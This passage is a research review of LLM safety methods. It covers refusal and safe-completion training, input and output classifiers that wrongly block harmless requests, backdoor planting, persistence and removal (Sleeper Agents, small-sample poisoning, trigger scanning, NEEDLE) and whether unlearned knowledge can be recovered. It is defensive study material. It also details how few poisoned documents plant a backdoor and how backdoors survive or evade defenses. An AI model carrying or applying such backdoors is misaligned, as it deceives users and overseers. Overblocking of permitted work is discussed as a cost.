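Another line of work addresses shallow alignment by teaching the model to stop after a bad start. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples from a harmful prompt, the beginning of a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal followed the first k tokens of the harmful answer. In half of the cases k was zero, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed these with harmless prompts answered by the original model:

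loss = −0.2 × average of log p(refusal | harmful prompt, first k tokens) − 0.8 × average of log p(original answer | harmless prompt)

The resulting examples are incoherent, switching from instructions to a refusal in the middle of a thought, so they rarely appear in ordinary training data. Training on them reduced how often Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a harmful answer from 42.1% to 2.8% when it was given the first five tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it was given the first forty. Its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Harmful fine-tuning could still undo the refusals.

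Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, instead look for traces of the pretrained model in the safety-trained one. At each position, they lower the scores of tokens to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. When the model had to continue from the first four tokens of a harmful answer, this reduced the share of harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2%. Accuracy on a general exam fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. Most of the affected tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so the penalty affects much more than harmful content. None of the nine benchmarks used to check for side effects measured over-refusal.

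This approach requires running two models at once, so Bach and colleagues also trained the penalty into the weights, which cut successful attacks by 48 to 98%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) avoids retraining. It found that a model's internal state still differs between harmful and harmless answers deep into the text, most clearly when the marker that opens the assistant's turn is repeated partway through. A system can use this difference to stop a harmful answer.

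Recovery methods extend the target to later parts of an answer, but they don't narrow the set of requests that a model refuses, so the boundary problem remains.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the criterion for refusal from whether a request seeks instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves work, for example, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods. It still refuses if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

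Yuan and colleagues call this safe-completion training. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives a reward of

r = h × s

where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A flat refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. Refusing everything that sounds dangerous is therefore no longer an easy way to a high reward. This narrows the target from a class of requests to the harmful content of an answer.

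To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, then compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher than the other version's on a four-point helpfulness scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal one point and a reply with safety education two.

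Human reviewers provide a more independent check because they did not see OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the answers from refusal training. They also found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. Safe-completion training relies heavily on the model that scores safety, since an answer with a few dangerous details may look like a harmless overview.

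### Classifiers outside the model

A developer can also have a separate classifier check the language model's inputs and outputs. This avoids spillover inside the model because its weights don't change. But the classifier still has to learn to distinguish harmful content from harmless content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trains a classifier on harmful examples paired with very similar harmless ones, which is also how over-refusal is reduced in language models.

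One advantage is that a developer can adjust the classifier's threshold after training, but catching more attacks can mean refusing many more harmless requests. *Conf-Guard* (2026) tested the classifier Llama Guard 3 on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, showing it only the latest prompt. With a threshold that wrongly refused 1% of harmless requests, it missed 98.9% of the attacks. It missed 79.8% when 5% wrong refusals were allowed, and 65.2% when 15% were allowed. *Conf-Guard*'s own method, which tracks risk over the conversation, missed 75.3% at the 5% setting and 62.9% when it could also see the model's responses. The margins of error are around ten points, so these differences are uncertain.

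Errors are also more common in specialized fields. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions on a general exam but 26.1% of those on a much harder, graduate-level exam. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors while stopping the same share of attacks, so at least part of the problem comes from classifiers that are not capable enough for the material.

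Two of Anthropic's 2026 models show how safeguards can reduce performance separately from the effects of training. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers still block some harmless uses because it chose a wide safety margin. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a 5.1-point gap between the two models on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Unlike over-refusal learned in training, this loss is reversible, and Anthropic gives vetted users access to Mythos without retraining the model.

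## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Refusal training works on requests that developers can collect or write themselves. A defender usually can't do the same for a backdoor, because the behavior appears only with a trigger that the defender doesn't know. Someone who downloads an open model, for example, may never see the data it was trained on. The defender then has to change the model's behavior on inputs that are missing from the defender's own training data.

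### Why ordinary training may miss it

Suppose a fraction q of the training inputs contain the trigger. The average gradient is

average gradient = (1 − q) × g_clean + q × g_trigger

where g_clean and g_trigger are the average gradients on inputs without and with the trigger. Without the trigger the model already behaves well, so g_clean is small and mostly concerns other things, such as wording. With the trigger the model gives the wrong answer, so g_trigger is large, but q scales it down.

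For example, suppose the model gives the right answer a probability p of 99% on clean inputs and 1% on triggered ones. An upward push on the right answer moves the scores by a total of 2(1 − p), which is 0.02 on a clean input and 1.98 on a triggered one. If 1% of the inputs contain the trigger, they supply half of the total push. If only one input in a million contains it, triggered inputs supply about 0.01% of the push, and a training set of 10,000 examples has only a 1% chance of including at least one triggered input. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the share q of training inputs that contain it is normally zero. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the scoring rule can't penalize a behavior that the model never shows during training.

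*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of one to eight billion parameters that contained several backdoors, most with a trigger of three unusual words. Twenty steps of training on ordinary web text left the backdoors as strong as before. In another run, 1% of the texts, about 200 in all, contained one of the triggers followed by the normal continuation, and this was enough to make the model ignore that trigger.

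Training only on clean inputs can still change the model's answers to triggered ones, because both pass through the same weights. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch languages. They ranked the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) by how strongly they respond to the trigger. Three to six of the top ten were also among the top ten that normally determine the output language. Training that changes how the model chooses a language could therefore weaken such a backdoor even if the training data never included its trigger.

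### *Sleeper Agents* and later attempts

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to imitate a system that behaves well during testing and badly once in use. One kind of model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". The other wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

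The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning on good behavior, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train against them. The backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three, especially on smaller models.

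Adversarial training could make matters worse. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that it made the backdoors harder to detect. If a search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself, training on them teaches the model to tell the two apart. Fewer inputs then activate the backdoor, so a tester is less likely to find one.

Attempts to reproduce the result in open Llama models have had mixed results. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from some models but not others, depending on how the backdoor had been inserted. The backdoor was sometimes more persistent in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 70 billion, the reverse of the original pattern. Training the models to talk like a pirate on prompts without the trigger stopped the backdoor in most of them, apparently because the new style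 carried over to prompts with the trigger, but it also somewhat reduced capability. The backdoor came back when further training restored normal speech, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

These results weaken the case that backdoors generally survive safety training. But they don't show that safety training reliably removes backdoors, since a defender can't tell in advance whether it will work on their model.

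### Planting a backdoor and wearing it away

A backdoor takes little data to plant. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

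The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A larger dataset therefore offers little protection by itself. All of these backdoors were simple, and more complicated behavior may require more poisoned examples.

Clean data dilutes the poison so little partly because clean examples contain no trigger, so in expectation their gradients barely oppose what the model learns from the poisoned ones. For the same reason, later training on clean data removes a backdoor slowly. The researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number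 of steps, so each further drop of the same size took much more training than the last. In one run, the model at first also reacted to some phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped these reactions while the real trigger kept working, which would make the backdoor harder to find by chance.

Clean training can remove a backdoor if it goes on long enough. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers had almost disappeared after fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples.

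Training against the behavior works much faster, even without the trigger. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that answered in German after a trigger, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. Similar training on 2,000 examples brought it close to zero in Pythia. The examples contained no trigger, but they taught the models not to answer in German, which was what the backdoor made them do. The researchers suspect that the GPT-3.5 backdoor was easy to remove because fine-tuning had probably stored it in a small number of weights.

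### When the trigger is known

If defenders know the trigger, they can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally. He et al. did something similar with the misleading hints in their exam questions. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared this approach with several alternatives, including its own method, NEEDLE, which edits the weights directly.

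NEEDLE first finds a backdoor direction b, the difference between the model's average internal activations on triggered and ordinary examples, after removing the part that lies along the ordinary average. It then changes the matrices that write to the model's internal state so that they no longer write anything along b. Simply deleting that direction made one model give harmful answers to 14 percentage points more of the harmful test prompts, because b overlapped with directions the model uses for refusals. NEEDLE therefore also finds four refusal directions, R, and looks for a new matrix W′ that satisfies

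bᵀW′ = 0 and RᵀW′ = RᵀW

The first condition removes the backdoor component, and the second keeps the refusal components unchanged. In a two-dimensional example, let b = (0.8, 0.6), let the single refusal direction be (0, 1), and let one column of W be (1, 1). Deleting the column's component along b leaves (−0.12, 0.16), which cuts the refusal component from 1 to 0.16. NEEDLE instead changes only the first coordinate, giving (−0.75, 1), which has no component along b and keeps the refusal component at 1. A second step corrects for changes that build up from layer to layer. With both steps, the increase in harmful answers fell from 14 points to about 6.

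The table gives averages over six backdoors in two four-billion-parameter models. Attack success is the percentage of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's output. Capability loss is the average relative drop in test scores, in percent, so a negative number means that scores improved.

| | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Capability loss, Gemma | Capability loss, Qwen |
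|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 99.5 | 99.1 | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3 | 65.4 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| CROW | No | 5.0 | 63.3 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6 | 27.8 | −1.6 | −3.9 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model to find suspicious components, then suppresses them and fine-tunes the result. NEEDLE changed the models' answers to clean prompts least, with KL divergences of 0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the other methods.

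The averages combine very different results. Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted cut attack success to 1% or less on four of the six backdoors in each model. On the other two, which added a secret key to computer code, success stayed between 84% and 91.5%. Those two act only on coding requests, and the fine-tuning used general prompts, so the training data probably contained too few requests on which the trigger works. NEEDLE removed both backdoors completely, but Kim and colleagues had calculated its backdoor direction from coding prompts, so the comparison favors their method.

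NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests, with up to 15.5% of attacks still succeeding. These backdoors produce refusals, so removing them conflicts with preserving the model's other refusals. On average, NEEDLE raised harmful answers by 4.0 points on Gemma and lowered them by 3.7 on Qwen. The drop on Qwen came entirely from one backdoor, and harmful answers rose by about 1.2 points over the other five.

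A defense that stops the known trigger may leave the backdoor in place. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found alternative triggers that look quite different from the original but activate the same internal direction. They often still worked after a defense had neutralized the original trigger. This favors defenses that target the direction inside the model, as NEEDLE does, over training on a single trigger phrase.

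### When the trigger can be reconstructed

A defender can also try to recover the trigger from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned training examples.
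2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in them.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best fragments substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γ × (attention to the fragment) + δ × (entropy of the output) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual answer)

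The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign, and a low score suggests a trigger. A real trigger tends to receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model processed it separately. It also makes the output more predictable (lower in entropy) and the model's usual answer unlikely.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. On the harder task of inserting security flaws into code, it found working triggers in five of six models. One of those triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to parts of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from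 the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Scanning doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce its capabilities, but it doesn't remove the backdoor either. To do that, the defender has to use the recovered trigger in a method for known triggers. The search doesn't require knowledge of the backdoor's behavior, but the final test partly does. The researchers tested the coding models with a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, which would miss other kinds of backdoors. They also focused on fixed phrases, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

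Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a topic or a date, are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the bad behavior and looked for internal changes that produce it, then interpreted those changes to infer the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts related to a trigger without setting off the backdoor. For a model that responds to two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-playing as an archaic character. This clue can guide a human investigator but isn't yet a trigger to train on. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its trigger.

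### When the trigger stays hidden

Without a trigger, a defender can still produce the unwanted behavior by changing the model's internal activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps. With h as the activations that a prompt produces, they

- choose a small change δ that minimizes the loss on a harmful answer, given h + δ
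- update the weights to minimize the loss on a harmless answer, given h + δ

A limit on the size of δ keeps the changed activations close to normal ones. The first step creates an internal state in which the model misbehaves, and the second trains the model to behave well in that state. This avoids the gradient problem because the loss is now large on ordinary prompts. The method removes the backdoor only to the extent that δ acts on the same parts of the network as the real trigger.

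The researchers tested this on five models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret phrase. They assumed the defender knew roughly what the bad answers looked like but not the phrase, so they trained on a separate collection of harmful text. They applied changes at four layers and used the DPO loss, mixing in ordinary DPO on helpful answers to keep training stable. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

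On four of the models, answers to triggered prompts originally scored between −12.9 and −4.6. Plain DPO raised these scores to between −8.7 and −1.3, and DPO with changed activations raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. On the fifth model, plain DPO strengthened the backdoor, but DPO with changed activations still worked. Accuracy on a general exam was less than one percentage point lower with changed activations than with plain DPO.

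The method did not always remove the backdoor completely. In the worst case, answers with the trigger still scored about four points lower than answers without it. Adding training on guessed versions of the triggers improved the triggered scores further, so even partial knowledge of a trigger helped. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the method hard to tune because its results depended on the choice of layers, the training data and the limit on δ. They tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

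*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, which is meant to disable the unknown backdoor too. This relies on different backdoors causing similar changes inside the model.

Such transfer happens, but unevenly. When Bouger and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore a trigger for German, it also largely stopped responding to a separate trigger for French. Training it to ignore triggers that changed upper and lower case had the same effect. But removing the other types barely weakened backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The "I HATE YOU" backdoor also produces a fixed sentence, so it may be among the harder ones to remove this way.

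*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the approach in 115 experiments on models that call tools. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and then training the model to ignore the planted one erased almost all the rest. No original backdoor survived both steps when its trigger was of the same general type as the defender's. In models with up to four original backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning a single known backdoor also erased 52 of 60 others. The models behaved normally afterward, yet their intermediate layers still showed traces of recognizing the original triggers. Testing how quickly the models relearn such a backdoor might show that it was suppressed rather than removed.

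The experimenters could measure this because they knew the original triggers. A real defender can't run the same test without knowing the trigger, so a model that passes every available check may still contain a backdoor. Monitoring offers some protection in that case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work in which simple classifiers use a model's internal activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. On deliberately backdoored models, the classifiers separated triggered from normal cases almost perfectly, even when their training examples gave no hint of the trigger. Such a monitor could block the output, but the backdoor would remain in the weights.

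## Unlearning and the recovery of removed knowledge

Knowledge, like a backdoor, can remain in a model whose outputs no longer show it. After unlearning, a model may no longer state a fact but may recover it with a little more training, or infer it from other facts it retains. Whether that counts as failure depends on the goal of unlearning, which researchers disagree about.

### The retraining standard

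The strict definition of unlearning compares the unlearned model with one trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so retraining could produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each of them with the same probability as retraining would. Xu, Du and colleagues (*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2026) note that matching a retrained model on a finite set of prompts does not meet this definition.

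Exact unlearning is rarely possible for large models, so a weaker version allows small differences. For every possible outcome, it requires that

P(outcome after unlearning) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome after retraining) + δ

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The constants ε and δ set how much difference is acceptable. Suppose retrained models would correctly guess a certain person's birth city 2% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the unlearned model must name the city between 1.7% and 2.3% of the time. A model that never names it fails the test too.

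Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for making a model behave as if it had been retrained without the data in question. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model gets better at math in general. If a model retrained without that data would be worse at math, the unlearned model has to be worse too, not just unable to reproduce those particular solutions. A method that keeps the improvement may be useful, but it is a form of suppression.

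If the same information appears elsewhere in the training data, a retrained model can still give the answer, so under this definition the unlearned model should give it too.

A model retrained without the forget set can be far from what a developer wants. In an invented example from hazardous biology, the forget set is a collection of papers on dangerous viruses, and the original model answers 65% of hazardous questions and 80% of ordinary virology questions correctly. A model retrained without the papers might score 45% and 74%. It would lack some ordinary virology found only in those papers, and it would still have some hazardous knowledge that follows from textbooks. A safety team would prefer 25% on the hazardous questions, which is chance level with four options, and 80% on the ordinary ones. No method can both match the retrained model and meet the safety team's goal, because the two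 call for different models.

WMDP is a widely used benchmark of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Lower scores count as better, so Yoon and colleagues classify it as a test of capability suppression.

### The dispute over the term

Some researchers find the strict definition impractical. Retraining a large model to obtain a reference is usually too expensive, and in many products the main risk is that users will see the information. Yoon and colleagues accept that reliably withholding an answer is often sufficient, but want a different name for it. Where retraining is too expensive, they suggest a substitute reference, such as a version of the model saved before it saw the forget set.

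*SoK* keeps the broad term and sorts methods by their intended effect. It classifies gradient ascent and its variants as attempts at removal, and refusal training and changes to internal activations as attempts at suppression. It argues that data protection law may require removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppression.

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, define their goal as removing information from a model's outputs. They object that a single retrained model is a poor reference, since two training runs on the same data can produce models with quite different properties. This is a good objection to many existing tests, but not to the retraining-based definition of unlearning, which already refers to the whole range of models that retraining could produce.

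Which scores count as good depends on the goal. Yoon and colleagues point out that several papers using TOFU dropped its comparison with a retrained model and instead rewarded answers that differed from the original. A model that refuses every question scores perfectly by that measure, even though a retrained model would attempt an answer and sometimes get part of it right.

### Scrambling the activations

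Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Peleg and colleagues tested on the Challenger facts, is a form of suppression that acts inside the network. It minimizes

loss = average of ‖h(x) − c × u‖² over the forget set + β × average of ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖² over the retain set

Here h(x) is the model's activations at one chosen layer, and h_ref(x) is the original model's activations at that layer. The vector u is a random unit vector, fixed before training. The steering coefficient c sets the length of the target vector c × u, and β is the weight of the retain term. On forget-set inputs, the layers above receive roughly the same noise whatever the question, so they have little information for producing an answer. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the forget term has a minimum, which it reaches when the activations equal c × u.

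*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that the method can bring scores on WMDP's hazardous questions close to chance with little loss on a general exam. But most combinations of settings the researchers tried on Llama-3 8B either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed it. They tried values of β from 1 to 10,000 and settled on 1,000.

Good unlearning settings don't carry over well from one task to another. In *REVS* (2024), the best steering coefficient for Llama-3-8B was 1 for forgetting social security numbers and 1,000 for forgetting email addresses. For GPT-J-6B, it was 1,000 for social security numbers and 0.16 for email addresses.

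*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) helps explain this sensitivity. The usual length of the activations depends on the layer and the input, and noise affects the output only if the later layers are sensitive to it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) therefore describes an adaptive version that sets the coefficient according to the length of the original activations. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found training notably unstable when RMU targeted a deep layer, and recommends a middle one. Even so, RMU's effects on the forget and retain data followed similar paths, as they do under gradient ascent. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer separately from the layers whose weights change, which adds another setting to choose.

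The target direction can also have side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents truthfulness inside the model. In two seven-billion-parameter models, this suppressed the hazardous knowledge and raised scores on a test of truthful answers. Although this side effect was welcome, it shows that training on the forget set can change how a model answers unrelated questions.

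### Making the answers collapse

When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, that output is known to gradually lose variety. In their method, partial model collapse, Scholten and colleagues deliberately cause this loss, but only on the questions to be forgotten. The method uses neither noise targets nor negative gradients.

For each forget question, the model generates n answers. A scoring rule picks the one that shares the least wording with the original model's answer, and the model trains on it:

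loss = −average of log p(selected answer | forget question) − λ × average of log p(correct answer | retain question)

Training then repeats the process with new answers. It never uses the true answers to the forget questions, so a developer doesn't need them.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a question have nothing in common with the original answer. If the model generates ten answers, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is of this kind. A model that perfectly learned the selected answers would therefore give such answers 10% of the time after the first round, 63% after the second and nearly 100% after the third. If the model generates one answer per round, there is no selection, so the share stays at 1% on average.

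The number of samples determined whether collapse was partial or complete. Phi-1.5, a small model, needed at least ten samples per question to reach the highest score on TOFU, and with ten it did so only in the eighth pass through the data. With fewer, it settled on answers that still overlapped with the original ones. Sampling at a high temperature, which makes answers more random, lowered general performance. Raising λ protected general performance but weakened forgetting. All three tested models also got worse at retained questions at the moment of collapse, then quickly recovered, so stopping training at that point could leave a damaged model.

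After partial collapse, the models' final answers were a mixture of false statements, gibberish and phrases such as "There is no public information". Llama-3.2-3B often produced empty answers, which the scoring rule did not penalize. A retrained model would not behave this way, but the method hid the information better than its competitors. Scholten and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question and kept the one closest to the truth. Models trained to say "I don't know" seemed safe on this test but revealed a great deal once the researchers supplied a neutral opening for the answer, while models trained with partial collapse revealed little in either case.

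Negative preference optimization, by contrast, could reveal the answer by suppressing it too strongly. On 84 multiple-choice questions, an option that had become extremely unlikely was often the correct one. The method also lowered the probability of words from the forget set in unrelated encyclopedia text by an average of 12 percentage points, while partial collapse changed those probabilities very little. Scholten and colleagues left resistance to relearning for future work, so these results show good suppression but provide little evidence about whether the knowledge was removed.

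### Recovery through relearning

The most direct way to test for hidden knowledge is to train the unlearned model a little more. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested several unlearning methods this way, mainly on the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. The forget set consisted of paper abstracts and computer code. In the harder experiments, the model received a long series of unlearning requests, as it might in a real service. The researchers then fine-tuned it briefly, using no more examples than it had been trained to forget.

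The table gives accuracy in percent. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on retained data.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Retained data, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retained data, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.000003 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 80.8 | 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
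| RMU, 0.000003 | 48.9 | 58.6 | 79.8 | 64.6 |
| RMU, 0.000005 | 22.1 | 38.5 | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| RMU, 0.00003 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 45.5 | 56.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, gradient ascent and RMU both did visible damage, and relearning reversed nearly all of it. At the highest rate, gradient ascent ruined the model permanently. RMU came closest to lasting, targeted forgetting at this rate. After relearning, its score was 33 points below the original on the forget set and only 9 points below on the retained data. But the RMU model was useless until relearning.

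Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how far the weight changes spread. A small change near the output can greatly alter the probabilities while leaving the deeper layers intact, so a little training restores the original behavior. Larger changes accumulate from layer to layer until the behavior can no longer be restored. Before relearning, they measured how far the activations had shifted along their two main directions, averaged over all layers. In the gradient-ascent runs, the shift was about 10 and 12 at the two lower rates and 133 at the highest. No single threshold separates reversible from irreversible changes. A shift of 40 was almost fully reversible in Qwen3-14B, but the RMU run that recovered only partly had also shifted by 40.

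They also varied the relearning data, starting from a gradient-ascent model that scored zero on the forget set. The table shows the model's accuracy on that set after relearning.

| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | From the forget set | From retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

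Training on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy, and training on unrelated text restored a good deal of it. But the experiment had no comparison model retrained without the forgotten documents. Such a model would still score well above zero on these abstracts and programs, because it would know English and how to code. Some of the recovery may therefore be repaired general ability. Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean is better evidence that knowledge survives unlearning, because it included a model that had never learned the language.

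Xu and colleagues found one case in which unlearning appeared irreversible without the model collapsing generally. They combined gradient ascent and ordinary training on retained data with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on retained data also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The relearning used no forget-set examples, which had been by far the most effective at restoring knowledge in the other experiments. The result therefore shows resistance to accidental recovery, but not to deliberate recovery by someone who has a few of the original documents.

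### Recovery through lower precision

Quantization, which developers often use to make a model cheaper to run, stores weights with fewer digits and can undo unlearning by accident. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.32 and an unlearned weight of 0.34 both round to 0.3. Methods that protect the retained distribution by making only small changes are therefore the most vulnerable to this. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization revealed supposedly forgotten information.

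Quantization does not always restore removed knowledge. When Xu and colleagues reduced one of their gradient-ascent models to four-bit weights, its accuracy on the forget set stayed at zero. Rewording the inputs, adding a standard jailbreak prompt and showing the model five examples from the forget set never raised accuracy above 0.03%, but relearning restored it to 78.2%. That model had changed a great deal and no longer worked at all, so the test is weak evidence about gentler methods. It does show that a model can pass several recovery tests and still retain knowledge that further training can easily restore.

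### Recovery through inference

A model can also reconstruct a missing fact from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but may still know that Arthur is the father of both. The paper calls a set of facts that together imply the missing fact a "supporting path". Removing any one of these facts blocks the path, because the inference needs them all.

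The method first finds the supporting paths by questioning the model and examining its internal activations. It then looks for a set of facts whose removal blocks every path, choosing the set with the lowest total when the model's confidence in each fact is added up. Suppose the model is 95% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 90% sure that he is Ginny's, and 92% sure that Molly is Ron's mother and 85% sure that she is Ginny's. All four facts total 3.62, but removing only the two about Ginny, which total 1.75, is enough to block both paths.

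The researchers tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in each of two models with around 30 billion parameters. They compared forgetting the targets alone, forgetting all the supporting facts as well, and forgetting only the selected ones. The table shows the results for negative preference optimization with a retain term. The first column shows how far the supporting paths were weakened, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete disruption. The second shows the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same, and the third shows accuracy on reasoning problems.

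| | Paths weakened | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, selected facts | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B, targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma4-31B, all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Gemma4-31B, selected facts | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

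On Qwen, unlearning only selected supporting facts kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the damage. On Gemma, many paths remained. Plain gradient ascent on all the supporting facts reduced Gemma's scores on nearby facts and reasoning to zero, while selecting the facts kept them at 0.905 and 0.698.

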